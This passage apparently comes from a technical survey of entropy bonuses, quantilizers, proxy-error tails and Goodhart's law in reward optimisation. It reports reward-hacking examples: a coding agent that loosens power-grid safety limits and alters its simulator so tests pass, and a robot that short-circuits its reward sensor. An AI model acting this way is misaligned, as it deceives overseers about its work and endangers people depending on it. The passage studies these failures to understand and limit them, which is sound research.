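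When the policy has a base distribution D, the bound does not depend on the number of options. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, give a short proof that the loss is at most τ times the divergence of the best policy from the base policy. For a single choice, this is τ log(1/D(a\*)). If people choose the top-scoring option one time in a thousand, the limit at τ = 0.1 is again 0.69, whether there are a thousand options or a billion. A long answer from a language model could easily have a base probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, which raises the limit to 11.5. The same expression limits how far the KL penalty's adversary can lower an option's reward, so passing over the rarest options can lose the most value, but the penalty also protects most against those options.

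### When the softmax bound is loose

The bound holds for any set of scores, but the actual loss depends heavily on the gaps between them. Suppose that one option has the top score and m others score lower by a gap g. The softmax policy's loss is

g · m e^(−g/τ) / (1 + m e^(−g/τ)).

The table gives this loss for a gap of 1.

| Total number of options | Bound at τ = 0.1 | Actual loss at τ = 0.1 | Actual loss at τ = 0.05 |
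|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.069 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.043 | 0.000002 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.38 | 0.98 | 0.002 |

The policy almost never picks the worse of two options, and the bound overstates the loss by a factor of more than a thousand. With a million options, each poor option is still about 22,000 times less likely than the best, but the poor options together receive 98 per cent of the probability.

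No set of scores reaches the bound. The loss is largest when all the other options score the same distance below the best, and that distance depends on n and τ. For 1,000 options at τ = 0.1, the distance is 0.54 and the loss is 0.44, about two-thirds of the bound.

Halving the temperature only halves the bound, but it reduces the actual losses in the table by factors of about 500 to 22,000. Müller and Cayci prove that this pattern holds generally in finite sequential problems. As τ falls, the loss shrinks like e^(−Δ/τ), up to a factor polynomial in 1/τ. Here Δ is the smallest long-run value lost by taking a suboptimal action in some state and acting optimally afterwards. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent, so the exponential rate cannot be improved.

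The proof treats 1/τ as time. As 1/τ increases, the softmax policy changes continuously, and each suboptimal action loses probability at a rate that approaches its shortfall in value. The action with the smallest shortfall loses probability most slowly, which is why the smallest shortfall sets the overall rate.

The exponential bound is less useful for problems with many near-ties. If the second-best option is only 0.001 worse than the best, Δ is at most 0.001, and the loss starts to decline exponentially only at temperatures well below that. The near-tie itself is harmless, because always choosing the second-best option would lose only 0.001. But a designer working at τ = 0.1 can't get a useful limit from the exponential bound and has to use τ log n or calculate the loss from the scores.

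### Temperature and the number of actions

A fixed temperature τ can mean mild spreading in one state and severe spreading in another. *Decoupling Regularization from the Action Space* (Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon, 2024) illustrates this with a choice between finishing immediately and moving to a second state that offers n equivalent ways to finish. All the routes earn the same reward, but the entropy bonus in the second state is worth τ log n, so the policy finishes immediately with probability only 1/(n + 1). With n = 1,000 and τ = 0.1, the policy still moves to the second state 87 per cent of the time when every way to finish there earns 0.5 less than finishing immediately.

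In a toy experiment, an agent had to cross an n-dimensional grid from one corner to the opposite one and lost 1 point per step until it arrived. With the entropy bonus weighted by τ = 0.4, the agent took an extremely long time to arrive in grids with more than six dimensions. A rough calculation explains this threshold. The agent has 2n possible moves, so moving completely at random earns an entropy bonus of 0.4 log(2n) per step. That bonus is 0.99 in six dimensions and 1.06 in seven, where it exceeds the 1-point penalty.

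Mohammadpour and colleagues propose dividing τ by the logarithm of the number of available actions. The loss from a single choice is then at most τ, however many actions are available, and the probability of finishing immediately in the two-route example is always 1/3. Penalising KL divergence from a uniform base distribution in each state means that a uniform choice among the n routes in that example earns no bonus, so the two equally good first moves each have probability 1/2.

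### Dropping poor options altogether

An entropy bonus leaves some probability on every option because raising an option's probability from zero increases entropy at an unlimited rate, which outweighs any finite gap in score. Nachum, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs*, study a bonus without this property. They replace entropy with a form of Tsallis entropy, ½(1 − Σₐ π(a)²), multiplied by a parameter α that plays the role of temperature. For a single choice, the best policy is

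π(a) = max(0, (R̃(a) − κ)/α),

where κ is the cut-off at which the probabilities add up to 1. Moving a little probability from the top option to an unused one raises the bonus by at most α per unit of probability, so it is never worth doing for an option that scores lower by α or more.

The next table compares these policies with softmax in the five-option example.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | E | Proxy value lost | True value if A is flawed |
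|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, τ = 1 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.46 | 5.63 |
| Tsallis, α = 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 3.75 |
| Tsallis, α = 4 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.44 | 5.78 |
| Tsallis, α = 20 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.69 | 6.66 |

At α = 4 the Tsallis policy is close to softmax but never chooses E. At α = 20 it is nearly uniform over A to D and still excludes E. No softmax policy can spread so evenly over the top four without also giving E a substantial probability.

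This form of Tsallis entropy is at most (n − 1)/(2n), so by the same argument as for softmax, the loss is at most α(n − 1)/(2n(1 − γ)), which is less than α/(2(1 − γ)) for any n. With a million options one unit below the best, the Tsallis policy with α = 0.1 loses nothing because it gives them all zero probability, while the softmax policy with τ = 0.1 loses 0.98.

Nachum and colleagues argue that softmax policies may be unsafe when there are many actions, because the small probabilities of poor actions add up. In their experiments, the sparse method did better than its softmax counterpart, especially with many actions. The sparse method is somewhat harder to compute, and the consistency equations they train it on guarantee only a nearly optimal policy, whereas the softmax equations guarantee an optimal one for their objective. Dropping actions protects only against those that the proxy already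 scores poorly. An overrated action at the top still gets the most probability, and a good action that the proxy underrates may get none.

### Continuous choices

Speeds, doses and steering angles can take infinitely many values, so a bound based on the logarithm of the number of options is useless. If the proxy has a simple shape, the bound can instead use the number of dimensions, which is the number of quantities the system can adjust independently. In *Simulated Annealing for Convex Optimization*, Kalai and Vempala prove such a bound for a linear objective over a convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points). Softmax sampling at temperature τ in d dimensions is on average within dτ of the best value.

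Their proof finds the worst possible shape for the set. Take the best point as the tip of a cone, and make the cone pass through the slice of the set where the objective equals the policy's average. Replacing the set with this infinite cone removes only points that are better than average and adds only points that are worse, so the average loss can only rise. In the cone, the size of a slice at distance y below the tip grows as y^(d−1), and the average loss is

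∫ y^d e^(−y/τ) dy / ∫ y^(d−1) e^(−y/τ) dy = dτ.

The loss grows with dimension because very little volume lies near the tip. With 100 adjustable quantities, a temperature of 0.01 can lose a full unit of value. A uniform draw over the near-optimal region also loses more as dimension grows. In a cone, its average loss is ε · d/(d + 1), where ε is the margin, so with 100 dimensions it loses 99 per cent of what designers think of as an upper limit.

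de Klerk and Laurent (2017), in *Comparison of Lasserre's measure-based bounds for polynomial optimization*, extend the dτ bound from linear objectives to any convex function that a system minimises, or equivalently any concave proxy that it maximises. They add the function's value as an extra dimension, apply the linear result in d + 1 dimensions and show that the extra dimension accounts for exactly τ of the loss. The bound is nearly exact for some problems. If a system minimises x between 0 and 1 at τ = 0.1, it loses 0.09995 on average.

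A learned reward model is unlikely to be concave, and without concavity the bound can fail badly. Suppose the proxy is 1 in a region that fills a millionth of the available space and 0 everywhere else. At τ = 0.1 the softmax policy loses 0.98 in proxy reward, as it did with a million separate options, whatever the dimension. This is a real loss if the region contains excellent choices, but if the high score there is a flaw in the proxy, the designers want the policy to miss the region.

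### Noise that designers switch off after training

An entropy bonus can also speed up training. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) compare training with and without an entropy bonus in small problems where the gradients are exact. Without the bonus, the shortfall after t steps shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and they prove this method can do no better. With the bonus, the policy approaches the softmax policy exponentially fast in t. Designers must then either accept the softmax policy's loss or lower the temperature during training.

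For continuous actions, *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* bounds the change in a policy's value from adding noise during training and removing it before deployment. Engineers often remove the noise because stochastic controllers for vehicles and industrial plants typically fall short of standards for reliability, safety and traceability. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each of d action dimensions, and total value changes by at most L per unit of change in the actions, then adding or removing the noise changes the policy's value by at most L√d σ.

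Adding noise to the best deterministic policy would lower its value by at most L√d σ, and the best noisy policy does at least as well as the result. The best noisy policy is therefore at most L√d σ worse than the best deterministic one. Removing the noise for deployment can change the value by up to L√d σ again, so the deployed policy is at most 2L√d σ worse than the best deterministic one. With four action dimensions, σ = 0.1 and L = 5, the bounds are 1 with the noise and 2 without it. The bound for the deployed policy cannot be made much smaller in general, because the shortfall is at least 0.28L√d σ for some problems.

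Removing the noise after training can still leave a shortfall, because training optimised the noisy policy. Suppose the proxy has a broad hill of height 9 and a spike of height 10 that is much narrower than the noise. Noisy attempts to reach the spike mostly miss it, so training settles on the hill, and the policy stays there when the noise is removed. If the spike was a flaw in the proxy, noisy training has helped the system avoid it without any randomness in deployment. Noisy training would not prevent the policy from settling on a flaw as broad as the hill, and small noise around the chosen action would not hedge against it.

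Less noise brings the deployed policy closer to the best deterministic one but makes training slower. With fixed noise, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of samples sufficient to reach it by 8. If the noise also has to shrink so that the deployed policy meets the target, the factor is 32 under extra smoothness assumptions and 128 without them. Designers can instead perturb the policy's parameters once per run, but d then counts parameters rather than action dimensions. For a network with a million parameters, √d is 1,000, compared with 2 for four action dimensions.

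### From proxy loss to true value

By the accounting identity, spreading raises true value when the mean overestimate falls by more than the proxy loss, so a bound on the proxy loss also bounds the fall needed. With 1,000 options at τ = 0.1, the proxy loss is at most 0.69, so any fall above 0.69 guarantees a gain, and a fall of 2 guarantees a gain of at least 1.31. If the mean overestimate stays the same, spreading can lower true value by up to 0.69, and if the mean overestimate rises by 1, by up to 1.69.

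How often the policy departs from a\* also matters. Let p be the probability that it still chooses a\*, and average over the alternatives in the proportions in which it chooses them. For a single choice, the identity becomes

J(π) − J(a\*) = (1 − p) × [(overestimate of a\* − mean overestimate of the alternatives) − mean score gap].

A small proxy loss can mean either that the alternatives score almost as well as a\* or that the policy rarely chooses them. A very low temperature reduces the loss mainly in the second way, which leaves little protection if the proxy overrates a\*. In the example with two options one unit apart at τ = 0.1, 1 − p is about 0.00005, so spreading gains only about 0.05 in true value even if the proxy overrates a\* by 1,000 more than the alternative. With a million options at the same gap and temperature, 1 − p is 0.98. Spreading then gains 8.8 if the proxy overrates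 a\* by 10 more than the others, and loses 0.98 if all the overestimates are equal. When many alternatives score nearly as high as a\*, spreading can protect against an overrated a\* with little proxy loss. For example, a uniform draw over 1,000 options with the same score gives up no proxy value and avoids a\* 99.9 per cent of the time.

None of these bounds gives the difference between the overestimate of a\* and those of the alternatives. They hold for every set of scores because their proofs don't use the true reward. If no error exceeds δ in magnitude, the difference can be anywhere between −2δ and 2δ, so a limit on the errors doesn't settle whether spreading helps. To estimate the difference, designers would have to judge the true value of a\* and a sample of the alternatives, or assume something about how errors arise.

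*Convex Optimization with Unbounded Nonconvex Oracles Using Simulated Annealing* studies a system that has to minimise a convex true cost F but can evaluate only an erroneous version of it. The problem is intractable with no assumption about the errors, but if the error is at most αF + β for fixed positive α and β, an algorithm can find a nearly optimal choice in polynomial time. This condition allows large errors only where the true cost is also large. With α = 0.2 and β = 1, for example, an option with a true cost of 100 will appear to cost at least 79. When α is small, the condition excludes the kind of error involved in reward hacking, in which a terrible option appears to be the best one available.

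## Probability models of proxy error: thin and heavy tails

Cost bounds leave open how much more the proxy overrates the top option than its rivals. A probability model of how errors arise can fill that gap. The simplest model treats each option's proxy score as its true value plus an independent random error:

R̃(a) = R(a) + e(a).

Whether the top-scoring option is a good choice then depends mainly on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly very large values become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. The normal distribution has a thin tail, so values many standard deviations above its mean almost never occur.

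### With normal errors, the top score stays the best bet

If true values and errors are both normal, with variances v and s, correcting for the optimiser's curse shrinks every score by the same factor, w = v/(v + s), so the highest score always has the highest expected true value. If spreading lowers the expected proxy value by L, the mean overestimate falls by only (1 − w)L and the expected true value falls by the remaining wL, however wide the draw.

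The next table shows the effect of keeping only the top-scoring options when true values and errors both have a variance of 1.

| Options kept | Expected true value | Correlation of score with true value among them |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top 10% | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 1.88 | 0.30 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.38 | 0.25 |

The correlation falls because the remaining scores are close together but their noise is as large as before. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) use this correlation to define two forms of the law. The law is weak when the correlation among the top scores is close to zero, which makes further optimisation useless, and strong when it is negative, which makes further optimisation harmful. With normal errors, they find only a very weak version because the correlation goes to zero extremely slowly.

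But the table also shows expected true value rising throughout, and the choice between the top option and a random draw depends on expected true value. The follow-up paper, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), therefore adds it to the definitions. The law is benign if the correlation vanishes but expected true value still rises to its maximum, as in the normal case; weak if expected true value stays below some level short of its maximum; and strong if it falls to its minimum.

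It stays benign when the error is correlated with true value, provided the two are jointly normal and true value varies more than the error does. With covariance c between them, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the expected true value above a high threshold m is about

m(v + c)/(v + s + 2c).

The numerator is the covariance between the score and true value. So under joint normality, if a proxy is positively correlated with true value over all the options, higher scores still predict higher true value on average among the highest-scoring options.

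### How true value can rise and then fall

Exponential errors are the borderline case. Suppose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and errors are exponential with a mean of 0.2. An option with a true value of 1 is then about 148 times as likely as an option with a true value of 0 to reach any given score above 1. Because this ratio doesn't depend on the score, the expected true value is about 0.81 for every score above 1. Spreading among options that score above 1 therefore doesn't change the expected true value.

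If the errors instead follow a power law, with a density proportional to x^(−3.5), the same ratio is about 11 at a score of 2, 1.4 at a score of 10 and 1.04 at a score of 100. Very high scores therefore give almost no information about true value, because a huge error must have produced them and huge errors are nearly as likely for bad options as for good ones. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's plot of this case for small errors, expected true value first climbs close to 1, then drops sharply back towards 0.5, the average without selection.

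They call this the strong form because the correlation turns negative. The follow-up's definitions make it only the weak form, because true value returns to its average rather than falling to its minimum.

A heavy-tailed error does less damage if true value has an even heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation between proxy and true value among the top scores then tends to 1, so the top-scoring option is an excellent choice. If the error has the heavier tail, the correlation eventually turns negative, but this may happen only under extreme selection. In one of their examples, it starts at about the top one in four million scores.

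They also report numerical results for log-normal errors, in which true value rises, falls and then rises again. They could not prove this pattern and warn that the computation may be unreliable. Any second rise must eventually reverse, because a log-normal tail is heavy enough to bring true value back to its average.

The outcome can be much worse when the size of the error depends on true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but has a thicker tail for worse options. As selection tightens, the worst options make up a growing share of the top scores, and expected true value falls without limit. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors tend to occur at low true values. Expected true value among options with a proxy score above 100 is about 0.0001 for one power-law error and about 0.000001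 for another with a lighter tail. The heavier tail gives the higher expected true value here, so heavier tails are not always worse when the error depends on true value.

Feedback between a system and its users is one plausible source of such errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender that adjusts its content to a user's answers, scored by a proxy that underestimates how far the user's tastes drift towards what they have already seen. Across 100,000 settings of the recommender, the proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with true value. Yet the setting with the highest proxy score had a true value of 986, while the highest true value of any setting was 56,539. They consider this result only suggestive because the model is so simple.

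### A thousand options, ten of them overrated

Suppose the true values of 1,000 options follow a standard normal distribution. The proxy score equals the true value for 990 of them and exceeds it by 20 for the other ten, which are chosen at random. Those ten options then have the ten highest proxy scores, so they make up the top 1 per cent.

| Rule | Expected true value |
|---|---|
| Take the highest score | 1.5 |
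| Draw from the top 1% | 0 |
| Draw from the top 2% | 1.3 |
| Draw from the top 5% | 1.7 |
| Draw from the top 10% | 1.6 |
| Take the highest score below the inflated group | 3.2 |

A narrow draw is the worst rule here because it picks only from the inflated group, whose average true value is 0, whereas taking the highest score at least gives the best of those ten. A draw from the top 5 per cent is the best of these draws, but its true value is only about 0.2 higher than that from taking the highest score, because it lowers the mean overestimate from 20 to 4 but also lowers the proxy value by about 15.8.

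The option with the highest score has an expected true value as high as 1.5 only because all ten scores have the same inflation. If the inflation varied widely between options, the highest score would usually belong to the option with the largest error, and that option's expected true value would be close to 0. The draw from the top 5 per cent would still have an expected true value of about 1.7.

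Softmax is a poor way to spread in this example. With a uniform base distribution, it achieves at most about 1.5 at any temperature. A temperature low enough to favour good options among the 990 puts nearly all the probability on the inflated ten, because softmax depends on the size of each score, whereas a draw from a top fraction depends only on rank.

Removing the suspect scores works far better than any of the draws. No genuine score exceeds 5, so designers who know this can discard every option that scores above 5 and take the highest-scoring one left, for an expected true value of 3.2. A draw from the top 5 per cent of the remaining options would yield only about 2.1.

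This depends on being able to tell inflated scores from uninflated ones. If the inflation were 3, the inflated scores would overlap with the best uninflated ones. Expected true value would then peak at about 2.0 for options scoring around 2.4 and fall to about 1.1 for options scoring around 3.7. A fixed choice at the peak would still beat a draw from the top 5 per cent, which has an expected true value of about 1.8, but designers who misjudged the peak's location could do considerably worse than the draw.

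### Should a quantilizer cut off the top?

The forum thread *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* raises the same idea for quantilizers. A quantilizer still sometimes picks the most extreme actions, which its designers fear most. The question is why it should not instead sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or simply take the action at the 99th.

In the 1,000-option example, a draw from the top 10 per cent has an average true value of 1.6, and excluding the top 1 per cent raises this to 1.8. But the cut weakens the quantilizer's 1/q guarantee, because spreading the same probability over nine percentiles instead of ten raises the highest density ratio from 10 to about 11.1. The cut also lowers the proxy score, and it increases the expected harm if the harmful actions lie between the 90th and 99th percentiles. Always taking the action at the 99th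 percentile would remove the guarantee altogether when single actions have tiny base probabilities.

The disagreement is therefore about what the designers know. A comment on *Explained simply: quantilizers* recommends quantilizing when designers can specify a safe base policy but know only that costs are never negative. One reply points out that cutting off the highest-scoring actions can be optimal if we assume the proxy's accuracy deteriorates faster towards the top. It adds that designers who knew the distributions of true value and of a heavy-tailed error could calculate the best percentile and take the action at that percentile every time.

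That agrees with the expected-value proof. *AISC team report*, from a group at the 2023 AI Safety Camp, also focuses on what an agent would have to know for maximising expected utility to be the wrong procedure. However, small mistakes about the distributions, especially the distribution of true value, can shift the best percentile considerably.

A second objection in the thread is that cutting off the top may exclude the plans that ambitious tasks need. A 99th-percentile plan is good enough for stacking blocks, but curing cancer probably requires a plan that people would almost never produce, and a rule against unusual plans would exclude it. *Would it help to cut off the top few percent*, a page of questions and answers on AI safety, concludes that the cut plausibly helps but has no provable guarantee.

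### Unlimited proxy value at almost no KL divergence

Developers of language models usually limit optimisation with a penalty on KL divergence from the untuned model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can fail completely. If the untuned model's proxy scores have a heavy upper tail, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the untuned model.

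The construction leaves the model almost unchanged. Choose a high threshold t, raise the total probability of scores above t to c/t, and scale down everything else slightly. The average score rises by at least about c, because a probability of c/t multiplies scores above t. The divergence is roughly

(c/t) × log[(c/t)/P(t)],

where P(t) is the original probability of a score above t. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the whole expression shrinks to zero as t grows. The table works this out for c = 10. The power-law tail has P(t) = t^(−3) and the exponential tail has P(t) = e^(−t).

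| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL divergence, power-law tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The average score rises by about 15 in every row for the power-law tail and about 10 for the exponential tail. With a normal tail, the divergence would be about 5,000 at the first threshold and keep growing.

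In the last row, 99.999 per cent of the answers are still ordinary. If true value has a thin tail, the few extreme answers cannot raise its average much, so expected true value is no higher than the untuned model's, while proxy value can be made as high as one likes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, meaning that the optimisation adds no true value, though the policy could also do harm if the rare answers are bad enough.

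A cap on the density ratio would rule out this particular policy. In the first row, the policy raises the probability of exceeding 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred, a factor of ten million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise it by a factor of at most 100. The KL divergence can stay small despite the larger increase because it averages the logarithm of the ratio, and the increase affects only one answer in a hundred.

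Thin tails prevent the problem because they limit how much a policy can raise its average score for a given divergence. Kwa and colleagues show that a softmax policy achieves the largest gain. With a thin tail, this gain is finite and approaches zero as the divergence does. For normally distributed scores, it is √(2 × KL) standard deviations, so a KL divergence of 0.15 can raise the average score by at most 0.55 standard deviations.

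If the error is also independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, the optimal policy's expected true value grows without limit as designers relax the penalty. The softmax formula shows why. Its weight splits into two factors,

exp(R̃/τ) = exp(R/τ) × exp(e/τ),

and with independent errors the second factor does not affect the distribution of true value. The policy then earns the same true value as a softmax policy that optimises the true reward at the same temperature. With heavy-tailed errors, the second factor has an infinite average and the formula no longer defines a policy.

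Independence is essential to this. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true value is standard normal and the proxy is exact for every option except those with true values between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with a variance of 4. The errors are thin-tailed and average zero, yet the very highest scores nearly all come from those middling options. Expected true value approaches a limit instead of growing. (Their footnote gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, since among the middling options the better ones still reach a high score more easily.)

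Two further theorems cover the simplest form of spreading, a policy that draws at random from all options scoring above a threshold. If errors are independent and have a sufficiently heavy tail, and true values have a lighter one, the policy's expected true value falls back to the base average as the threshold rises. If errors are independent and sufficiently thin-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, the policy's expected true value grows without limit. So randomising among very high scores does not correct for heavy-tailed errors, though a lower threshold might, as in the 1,000-option example.

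### What the reward models' scores looked like

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (word fragments), and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores for Llama's text looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

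Because sampling seldom reaches the extreme tail, they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best sequence they found scored only modestly higher than ordinary text, and Llama was astronomically unlikely to generate it. A policy that used it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and would raise the average score by less than 0.03, so the low-divergence exploit in the theorem was not available here.

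This is only partly reassuring, and it covers just two fairly small models. The search reached a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and a thin-tailed proxy score suggests thin-tailed errors but doesn't prove them. Thin-tailed errors that are independent of true value would also rule out the rise and fall in true performance that other researchers have measured in language models. Kwa and colleagues think this pattern probably occurs because errors depend on true value, so the answers that the proxy overrates tend to be bad.

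The theorem proves that policies with this exploit exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Ordinary training with a KL penalty may well find other policies with a larger divergence and better answers. Kwa and colleagues think the danger is greater if developers hold the divergence at a fixed level. Once the proxy value is large, the easiest way to raise it further may be to make the rare exploits more extreme and let the quality of ordinary answers decline.

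A bounded reward removes heavy tails, but it can introduce another error. If a trading system's reward caps both profits and losses, a ruinous loss is penalized no more than a loss at the cap.

### When full optimisation is catastrophic

The tail models treat options as a list of scores. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) instead ask how much designers must communicate about their preferences before a highly capable system can safely maximise the proxy. The proxy scores only outcomes, and designers set it before the system learns how its environment works. The system then picks the policy with the highest expected proxy score in the real environment.

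Marklund and colleagues compare this with two baselines. The first is an uninformed policy, which uses no knowledge of the environment or the true reward. For example, a robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is a policy that maximises an uninformed reward, meaning an arbitrary objective. A very capable system that did this might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. The researchers assume that the second baseline is worth much less than the first, and they call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold V† between the two.

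Their main theorem gives the minimum number of bits of information about the true reward that a proxy must contain to keep a full optimiser above V†:

bits ≥ (1/p) × KL(V† ‖ V̲).

Here V̲ is the value of optimising the best uninformed reward, plus half the standard deviation of its results. The KL term is the divergence between two coin tosses with success probabilities V† and V̲. The number p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable system could bring about any one chosen outcome.

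The factor 1/p arises because designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. If each outcome is attainable in only one environment in a thousand, the proxy has to identify about a thousand safe outcomes so that one will be available. With V† = 0.5 and V̲ = 0.001, the KL term is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy then needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte.

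Marklund and colleagues consider much larger numbers. In their example, a coding agent runs an energy grid and is rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests. It loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Describing one complete outcome for such an agent might take terabytes, and they suggest that designers might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. But the KL term depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long they take to describe. If one outcome in a thousand were safe, selecting a safe one would take only about 10 bits.

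The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed, so knowing that one outcome is good doesn't help predict whether similar ones are. It further assumes that true rewards are independent of which outcomes the environment makes possible. In an extension, outcomes can form groups with the same reward, and p then refers to reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that the extension changes little, because similar outcomes are likely to be attainable or unattainable together. That is debatable, because if designers can describe one broad group, such as "the grid keeps running normally", that a capable system could reach half the time, 1/p is at most 2 and the bound is tiny.

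Spreading over the proxy's top-ranked outcomes would not help much under these assumptions. If the proxy is uninformative, all high-scoring outcomes are equally likely to be bad, so a random draw from them is no safer than the top one. The protection comes from staying close to an uninformed policy.

### Some pressure beats none

Marklund and colleagues prove a second theorem about that kind of restraint, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The system starts from a uniform draw over the best uninformed policies and maximises

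λ × expected proxy reward − KL divergence from that draw.

The solution is a softmax policy with a temperature of 1/λ, so λ measures optimisation pressure. No matter how little information designers can communicate, some proxy within that limit, optimised at some pressure above zero, gives the system a higher expected true value than the best uninformed policy. The theorem requires finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that the best uninformed policies differ in true value.

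The softmax formula makes this plausible. As λ rises from zero, true value first changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and true reward under the starting draw. If that covariance is positive, a small increase in λ therefore raises true value, even if the proxy is unreliable at its highest values. At larger λ, the effect on true value depends on whether the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed or dependent.

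The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but not that a designer's own proxy is suitable. It also doesn't give the right value of λ or show how quickly true value falls beyond it, and the gain over the uninformed policy could be very small. Marklund and colleagues suggest continuing to learn people's preferences after deployment as one way to avoid the trade-off, but their theorems cover only a proxy fixed in advance.

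Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on optimisation set on principle. The tail models support the first claim, at least for designers who know only the correlation ρ between the proxy and true value. For a bounded true value and power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting no more tightly than the top √(1/ρ² − 1) of options. With ρ = 0.99 this is the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. But in their example where true value is also heavy-tailed, the same formula gives the top one in 256, while the harm begins only at about one in four million.

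The theorems derive the strong form of Goodhart's law from particular tails and particular kinds of dependence, and nobody has yet shown which tails and dependence real proxies have. The theorems therefore don't establish the further claim by Maier and colleagues that the strong form is the plausible default under heavy optimisation.

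## Experiments in gridworlds and simulated control

In a simulation, researchers can specify both rewards, train a system on the proxy and then look up the true value it earned. They can therefore measure both brackets of the accounting identity, which the designers of a real system cannot. The tests described here run from a grid of 25 tiles in 2017 to simulators of traffic and epidemics in 2024. A spread policy may do better in such a test because it is random or because it stays close to behaviour that was already safe, and few of the experiments vary one without the other.

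### Random draws with no trusted base

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied agents whose reward signal is wrong in some states. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum score. If the signal can be wrong in any way, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. This is because, for every true reward R between 0 and 1, the reversed reward 1 − R could have produced the same observations. Over t steps, a policy's true totals under the two rewards add up to t, so a policy that does well under one does badly under the other.

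They therefore assume that at most m of the n states have a wrong reward and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. They also assume that good states are common, in the sense that for any δ, at most a share δ of the states have a true reward below δ. Even then, an ordinary learner can do almost as badly as possible, and so can a Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. Both settle on a single state, which may be one with a wrong reward.

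Their quantilising agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. It gives these states equal probability, so it has no trusted base distribution and amounts to a uniform draw from the near-optimal region. At least (1 − δ)n states qualify and at most m of them are corrupt. If the corrupt ones are worth 0 and the others δ, the average regret per step is at most

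1 − δ(1 − m/((1 − δ)n)).

Raising δ leaves better sound states, but fewer of them to dilute the corrupt ones. The best choice is δ = 1 − √(m/n), which gives a regret of at most 1 − (1 − √(m/n))². This bound is 0.06 with one corrupt state in 1,000, 0.19 with one in 100, and 0.53 with one in 10.

How much randomizing protects the agent depends on what it draws from. Suppose one action leads to a good state worth slightly less than 1, and many other actions lead to a corrupt state that appears to be worth 1 but is worth 0. A softmax policy spreads its probability over actions, so it nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, whereas an agent that draws between the two states picks the good one half the time. Drawing among high-scoring policies has the same weakness as softmax, because many of them may collect their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues describe a more general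 agent that avoids this by matching each policy with the states that supply its reward, but its bound is often weak and they call it unsuitable for practical use.

One experiment tested the simple idea on a 5 × 5 grid. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles each had a true reward of 0.9. Empty tiles were worth 0.1. The ordinary learner used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action, and acted at random 10 per cent of the time. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps. The last row gives the calculated expected reward from choosing among the corrupt and goal tiles with equal probability.

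| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Fair draw (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

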